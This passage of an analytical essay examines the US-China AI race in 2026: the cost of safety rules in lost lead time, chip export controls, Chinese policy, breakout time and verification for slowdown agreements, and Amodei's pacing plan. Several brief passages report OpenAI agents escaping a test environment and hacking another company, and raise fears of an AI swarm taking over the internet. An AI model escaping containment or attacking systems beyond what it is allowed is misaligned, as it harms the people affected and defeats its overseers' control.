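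He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training a model such as GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a figure of 1%. He allows another 1% for outside audits and for tracking where chips are. With costs 2% higher, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large.

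His conversion also gives the amount of time lost. The table includes two harsher cases he raises and, for comparison, two changes in China's access to chips.

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | from 10 to 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | from 10 to 9.1 times | 2 weeks to 1 month |
| Ten such rules double the cost | from 10 to 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
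| Chip smuggling continues at its usual rate | from 31 to 10 times | 6 to 12 months |
| China can buy advanced American chips | from 10 to 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last two rows are rougher because they use Alexander's figures for the computing power each country would add during 2026. The difference is still large enough to support his main point that chip sales matter far more to the race than the safety rules he examined. He criticises David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, for opposing those rules while working to loosen the chip controls.

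Some rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that a small disaster could frighten the government into much heavier regulation, so light rules that prevent one may save time overall.

Opponents of regulation reply that small rules lead to larger ones. Alexander accepts that activists usually start with modest requests, and he thinks rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day. Others distrust the people who would write and enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, he also argues that established companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to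 keep newcomers out.

Amodei's newest proposal would slow AI development much more than the laws Alexander had in mind. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

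If Chinese companies kept their present pace, the longer of those delays would use up between 30% and 80% of a lead of six to 12 months. The actual loss would be smaller, because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy. A law would also apply to all American companies, so none would lose its place to a domestic rival by waiting.

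## How have the United States and China acted on this belief?

A government that thought a lead of months would decide everything would sell its rival no advanced chips, guard its developers' models as closely as nuclear secrets, and accept losses in trade and diplomacy to stay ahead. The US government has done some of these things and the opposite of others. China's government describes AI as a field of great-power rivalry, but its best-known AI policy is about spreading the technology through the economy.

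### Washington's plans for a race

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. This is still the most direct official call for a race. But Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, and competing private companies still build the most capable American models.

A year later the commission listed ten priorities, including medicines, quantum computing and Chinese equipment in the power grid, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission wanted customers to rent computing time on advanced chips over the internet instead of buying the chips. It put its recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it still wants a crash programme for AGI.

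The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. On the opening page, it claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country gains these advantages over years, by winning customers and building infrastructure, so the claim could be true even if a lead of a few months mattered little.

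### China as an argument against regulation

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, many people called for the industry to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, answered that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In the same post he said the United States was leading China and would continue to.

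Neither man said how much of the American lead a law would use up, which depends on the law. Alexander and Lifland estimate that rules on testing and reporting would delay the United States by days, while a compulsory wait before using each new model for research could delay it by months. An argument that treats both kinds of law alike is not based on the value of a lead, so it looks more like a justification for opposing regulation than the reason for opposing it.

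A state can reasonably fear falling behind even if no lead is decisive. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked what an American slowdown would mean for allies that want to buy non-Chinese technology. Losing those customers would hurt the United States even if China never gained the power to dominate it.

AI companies use the argument too. OpenAI has called AI a race that America "can and must win", as Edemilson Paraná notes in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). It has also cited China when arguing for more infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases of groups exaggerating foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain. They accept that some of the people involved probably believe what they say.

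Trump took the same position in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he opposed any "globalist" regulation that could restrain "SI", short for superintelligence, but conceded that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that Americans had just invented SI. His administration uses the term for today's AI and the chips that run it, so he was not claiming that anyone had reached superintelligence in the usual sense.

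### The chip rules

Chip policy is a better test of what officials believe, because restricting sales costs American companies money and angers the Chinese government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these restrictions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
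| October 2023 | Second rule on the same items | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits that varied by country | Tighter on paper, but never enforced |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of controls on affiliates of listed companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Looser |
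| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The first controls date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That was almost two years before *Situational Awareness* helped spread the idea that a lead of months could be decisive. The idea can't have caused the controls, though it may have helped keep them in place.

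The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, went furthest. It divided countries into tiers and restricted exports of model weights, the trained parameters of a model. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dropping the control on weights is an odd choice for a government that considers a lead in models decisive, though the control may have added little, because companies that sell access to closed models already have a commercial reason to keep their weights secret.

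The administration also loosened rules that were in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended that extension until 9 November 2026. In January 2026 it stopped refusing by default to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application individually. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders, and an American laboratory has to test chips from each shipment.

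Chinese customers may also receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers. If a million H200s go to American customers, up to 500,000 can go to China, a third of the combined total. BIS presented the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and said the conditions would help ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's. That is a much weaker aim than keeping the gap as wide as possible. Alexander estimated that letting China buy advanced American chips would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, though limited sales under licence should shorten it by less.

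The newest rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around US export controls by renting chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies use far more chips than that to train a frontier model. Linked data centres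 count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across them.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. Because BIS decides case by case, the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

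### Why did Washington tighten the rules in November?

Of all the chip rules, this one seems the most likely to have come from a belief that losing the race would be disastrous. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who heads the Treasury, has warned more strongly about losing the race than any other senior official. He had also publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

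But the government had more ordinary reasons to act. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. The rule came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings.

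Trump treated the lead as one interest among several. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. If he thought a few months would decide who dominated the world, he would have little reason to accept that delay.

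Many members of Congress want tougher export controls. The House has passed a bill to extend them to rented computing, and senators have proposed measures to track chips and let Congress review licences for sales to China. The Review Commission's 2026 report gives them some support, since it attributes the remaining gap in computing power mainly to the export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

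### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

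The accord is weak evidence against an all-out race. A government in such a race would regard outside auditors as a needless delay, but a voluntary promise is easy to make, and a company can abandon it when a rival gets close. The administration has accepted some caution from companies as long as no law requires them to slow down.

### What Beijing says and does

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure use, and a country could meet them with models six months behind the best.

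The Chinese government also wants to turn wide adoption into better AI. In 2020 it declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in 2023 it set up a national agency to help build a market for data. Factories and robots produce data that companies cannot collect from the open internet. Qazinform's *How China’s data strategy could reshape the AI race* reports the Review Commission's view that this could give China an advantage in industrial AI and robotics, although the quality of the data varies and some companies are reluctant to share it.

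The commission that called for a race to AGI in 2024 now gives much of its attention to a different contest, over deploying AI. Its vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, said the gap between the two countries in using AI in robots and other machines was compounding over time, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*. If he is right, wide adoption could also produce a lasting lead, though it would take years to build and would be mainly in manufacturing and robotics.

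Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In its 2025 safety framework, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI could make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026, Xi told a national conference, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control." He then said that countries should not stretch national security too far in AI. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, read this as a criticism of American chip controls.

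China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was the "main battleground" of global competition. He warned that it could threaten Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. His words show that Beijing considers AI vital to its power and security, but not that it believes the first country to reach superintelligence would win for good. A day later, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering".

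Chinese developers gave the Journal another reason for not slowing down first. They think they are months or more behind, and some regard a threat to humanity as a distant concern. Qian suggests staff at American laboratories may have seen more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. She also thinks Chinese researchers are less in the habit of assessing how AI affects society. A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to hurry, so its refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

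### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, sees a prisoner's dilemma "at two levels", among companies and between countries. On this view, competition pushes China's leaders towards superintelligence whatever they say about it.

Some Chinese companies, including Z.ai, openly say that their goal is AGI. In July 2026, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told staff that the company would spend the next two years working on AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project". If the project succeeds, China could enter an intelligence explosion without its government having decided to start one. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, particularly on understanding how AI makes decisions.

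Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the idea that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

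The claim that China is racing could be true regardless of where it originated. American companies have an interest in exaggerating China's ambitions, but China's government has an interest in hiding them and publishes little about its decisions. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh shows that people who say China is racing need evidence from China, rather than statements by American officials and companies.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Paraná compares the result to a security dilemma. His article appeared in a Chinese state magazine, but he accepts that the rivalry is real.

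The response to Mythos Preview fits this pattern. The model's skill at finding security flaws alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had done so. A month later, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger and called for continued chip controls. China's foreign ministry answered that Americans were using Cold War methods to hold back a rival. Each side's actions gave the other a reason to respond. But a government that learns of a powerful new hacking tool has good reason to want one even if it isn't thinking about a race to superintelligence.

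Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, describes a deep suspicion in China that any talks about restraint are meant to slow the country down, and this suspicion makes the pattern harder to break.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

A state that was racing to superintelligence would spend and organise differently from one that mainly wanted AI in its factories.

| Evidence | In a dash for superintelligence | In a push for wide adoption | So far in China |
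|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Most state money goes to a few frontier projects | Most goes to industry, robots and public services | Published policy favours adoption, but outsiders lack full accounts |
| Secrecy | Laboratories hide their best models and methods | Companies release them to win users | Most leading companies release their best models |
| Computing power | One or two laboratories get most of the chips | Many companies share them | Several companies compete for scarce chips |
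| Orders to laboratories | Automate AI research first | Build useful products | Beijing pushed companies to match Mythos |

The concentration of computing power may be the most revealing of these signs, because it is expensive and hard to hide. If six Chinese companies had equal amounts of computing power and the government gave all of it to one, that company would have six times as much as before. By the conversion from Epoch's work used earlier, this would equal roughly ten months of progress at the frontier, more than most estimates of China's lag. The real gain would be smaller, because the companies also need chips to serve their customers. A government that considered those months decisive would still have a strong reason to pool its chips, but the steady flow of competing Chinese models suggests that Beijing has not done so.

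Secrecy is harder to interpret. A Chinese company might stop releasing its best models because it wants to charge for them, or it might release one model while using a better one in its own research. An order to match an American hacking tool can also mislead, because it may be purely defensive. Several signs together would be much stronger evidence, for example if a leading laboratory stopped publishing, received chips from its competitors and moved its staff to a guarded site.

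The evidence from the same tests is mixed for the United States. Its leading developers keep their best models closed and spend heavily on frontier training, and their own AI already does much of their research. But private investors supply most of the money, and the chips are split among rival companies. A government order to pool those chips, or to end all chip sales to China, would be stronger evidence that the state is racing for a decisive lead than anything officials have said about winning.

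## Can rivals agree to slow down when months matter?

An agreement to slow down can last only if each side is confident that it can catch the other cheating before the cheater benefits. Fast growth leaves less time to catch cheating, but it also makes an agreement more valuable because a race would be more dangerous.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to gain a meaningful advantage after breaking an agreement. Suppose two equal rivals agree to stop improving their AI, but one secretly continues and doubles its AI's capability every four months. After three undetected months, its AI is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its rival's. That is less than the 2.8 times it would reach with a six-month lead at the same pace, so the honest side could probably recover.

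The table shows how the problem changes as progress speeds up. It assumes that a fourfold advantage matters, and that the honest side needs a month to restart its work once it discovers the cheating.

| Doubling time | Cheat's advantage after three months | Breakout time | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 4 months | 3 months |
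| 1 month | 8 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times | 4 weeks | almost none |

The factor of four is arbitrary, because nobody knows how large a gap would let one state dominate another. A secret project would probably have fewer chips than an open one and progress more slowly, so inspectors would have more time than the table suggests.

Breakout time also depends on where each side starts. If the United States is six months ahead, it already has a ratio of 2.8 and could reach four by cheating for two months. China would have to cheat for six months to draw level and for another eight to gain a fourfold advantage. On these figures, China has more to fear from a quick American breakout than the United States has from a Chinese one, although American sceptics usually worry about Chinese cheating.

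A state would gain less by cheating on a speed limit than by cheating on a complete stop. If both sides agreed to double capability only once a year, a state that kept doubling every four months would need 12 months to get four times ahead, instead of eight under a complete stop. But a speed limit would be harder for inspectors to check, because they would have to tell slow progress from normal progress.

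### Why fast growth makes a deal more valuable

In the trust game described earlier, each country expects −20 if both race and 0 if both hold back. If faster progress raised the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 50%, each would expect −50 if both raced. An agreement to hold back would then be worth 50 to each country instead of 20.

Time also becomes more valuable. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, an agreement to keep to today's pace would give safety researchers ten months to prepare for changes that would otherwise arrive in one.

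80,000 Hours recounts that David Sacks argued against slowing down because the American lead is short, telling an interviewer that "every month counts". But if every month counts, a year in which China verifiably held back would be worth a great deal to the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation could secure most of the benefits that racing promises, at much lower risk. They also point out that a state can influence whether its rival races, so it should not treat the rival's choice as fixed.

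### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

The follower has its own reason to distrust a pause. If both countries stop while the United States is 2.8 times ahead, China remains behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both slow to one doubling a year, the ratio stays at 2.8, but China needs 18 months instead of six to reach the current American level.

Under a shared ceiling, the United States would stop at its present level of AI, and China would continue until it reached the same level about six months later. alesziegler, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, expects either an equal ceiling or a continuing race with a few rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. He sees no good reason for Chinese leaders to accept weaker AI than America's, because they have watched their country catch up in one technology after another since 1990.

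China has refused to join arms control talks while rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, according to Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so a freeze would keep it in third place.

American supporters of talks tend to want the United States to keep a lead rather than accept an equal ceiling. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Two governments that both wanted to slow down could therefore still fail to agree on where each should stop.

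### The Iran nuclear deal

Breakout time was central to the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. American negotiators defined it as the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. They estimated it at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year.

Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. International inspectors watched its declared sites. If Iran objected to an inspection elsewhere, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute. That delay was tolerable when a breakout would take a year, but it would have used up between a quarter and two fifths of the breakout time Iran had before the agreement.

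The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In early 2023, a senior American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

The closest equivalent of a centrifuge in AI is an advanced chip. A country with fewer chips would need longer to break out, which would give inspectors more time. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of 27 times as many after three years. To keep the breakout time from shrinking, a limit on chips would have to fall by two thirds every year. Negotiators of the Iran deal faced a milder form of this problem, and they restricted research on faster centrifuges as well as the number in use.

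American export controls also lengthen China's breakout time by restricting its access to chips, which makes an agreement safer for Washington. But Beijing never consented to those controls, and they don't reassure it about an American breakout.

### What inspectors could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a strict agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous AI research, but people could keep using today's safe AI systems. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

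Inspectors could look for several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | How to check it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images and visits | A state could build underground or inside an existing factory |
| Chip stocks | Factory records, serial numbers and spot counts | Smuggled or undeclared chips don't appear in the records |
| Power use | Electricity meters, grid data and waste heat | A site can generate its own power, and other industries use as much |
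| Training runs | Saved copies of the model and a rerun of short stretches of training | The check may expose trade secrets |
| Staff | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be loyal, frightened or uninformed |

Large projects are the easiest to find. One Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Such a site also needs substations, cooling equipment and lengthy construction, all of which a rival can see from space.

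Power use can also suggest what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, whereas the demand from serving customers rises and falls during the day. An operator could disguise this pattern but would lose some efficiency.

The wording of an agreement affects how easy it is to check. A limit on the total power of a country's AI data centres is crude, but inspectors could measure it. Fist and colleagues prefer a more selective slowdown, in which companies that cross a danger threshold would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. This would give up fewer of AI's benefits, but the same chips would keep running in the same buildings, so inspectors would need to know what researchers were doing with them.

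### What inspectors could miss

A thousand H100 chips need about 1.4 megawatts, which a large office building can draw. They would take about 20 months to repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, based on outside estimates of its size. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same job would take seven months a year later and a little over two months the year after that. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a hidden project of this size could not overtake the leading companies by training a model from scratch. It could still test new ideas or improve a stolen copy of a stronger model.

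Algorithmic progress leaves even less to inspect. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code or in one researcher's memory, and satellites can't detect it. Interviews might reveal forbidden research at a laboratory, but a government could move a small team elsewhere. It could also hold back the results until the agreement broke down, then apply them to all its chips at once. Limits on chips alone might therefore hold for months or a few years but would become less reliable over time.

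*Silly* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects more broadly that other countries could easily detect nuclear tests even in the 1950s, whereas careful AI researchers work behind firewalls and air gaps that keep outsiders from watching. This is a good argument about algorithms and small experiments, but it is much weaker for frontier training, because an air gap does not hide a building, its power supply or the purchase of 100,000 chips.

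The tools for a strict agreement are not ready. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says he expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident with a large death toll. The United States would then have to make sure that China had stopped, he says, and "today we do not have the verification technology". He also calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

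The post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* similarly predicts that governments will not have several years to build an expert body before they must act. Its author expects the president to make critical decisions quickly, with whatever tools exist. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification now, although they are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. Developing verification first seems sensible, since the government can decide later whether to use it.

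### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks a way to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create one.

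The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signed with reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

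The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman suggested that society might need time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

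### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of that time. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled swarm could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

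His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
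3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Similar teams could help verify an international agreement, but China would have to let foreigners into its laboratories or provide inspectors whom Americans trusted.

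Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks this could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. The slowdown this requires depends on how far away the critical level is. At the present speed of one doubling every four months, AI would reach a level three doublings away in a year. To add a year, developers would have to work at half that speed, and to add two years, at a third. If the critical level is only one doubling away, adding one year would mean slowing to a quarter of the present speed.

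In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants developers to continue at a pace that lets safety work keep up.

### How the plan treats China

Amodei treats China as both a necessary partner and the rival that must not win. He thinks any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He supports the same kinds of limits on chips and distillation as Anthropic's May policy paper. In November he restated the third step as coordinating with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

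He does not expect a broad agreement soon. In remarks quoted in *Silly*, he hoped that Trump and Xi might ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but he thought a joint speed limit would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move faster.

In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci objects to the language of Amodei's essay. Amodei calls China authoritarian and a grave danger, and Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after that. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War arms talks that Amodei mentions. Softer language might help, but the terms on offer would still leave China behind.

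Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing which capabilities matter, how large the lead would have to be, or how that lead would turn into military domination. He also finds a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control yet treats US control of AI as the source of safety.

*America First*, a newsletter post, discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, since it needs a deal with China only if China could overtake it. The United States could slow down alone to some extent if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models. But the full slowdown Amodei hopes for, a year or two, is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so it would probably need Chinese cooperation.

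### Is the slowdown a form of containment?

China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's AI slowdown plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models.

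The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in a Global Times article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). His prediction was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that autumn. But those pauses were short, and neither needed China's agreement.

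The charge of containment has some basis. Amodei openly wants to keep the American lead, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. But his warnings about loss of control could be right, and slowing frontier development would also delay the American models that China fears. Beijing's objection is strongest against an agreement that slows both countries but leaves the chip controls in place.

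China rejected Amodei's plan, but the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that it takes the risks of AI seriously. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says China won't accept that its own progress is the problem, and notes that Beijing is planning a good deal of AI regulation. Washington turned down the slowdown too, and Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to CoinGape.

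### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the second meeting, in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", whereas China's statement referred to an AI dialogue.

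The governments still had to work out how the channel would operate. Experts interviewed by the broadcaster VOA suggested that one government might warn the other if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, or if an accidental attack shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other.

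The channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. It would not reveal a secret training run, because each side decides what to report. Schaefer thinks China might follow its COVID-19 approach and withhold information after a major security incident. The channel would be most useful if both governments practised with small incidents before a large one.

Before the third meeting, Bessent said the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could later help the two countries define a limit, although Bessent did not propose one.

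Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article quotes Xi on improved relations but not on guardrails.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.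 The promise also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow AI development.

In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to strong AI regulation. "Frankly, I won't allow that," he said, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced a limit on the pace of AI development by late November. Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.
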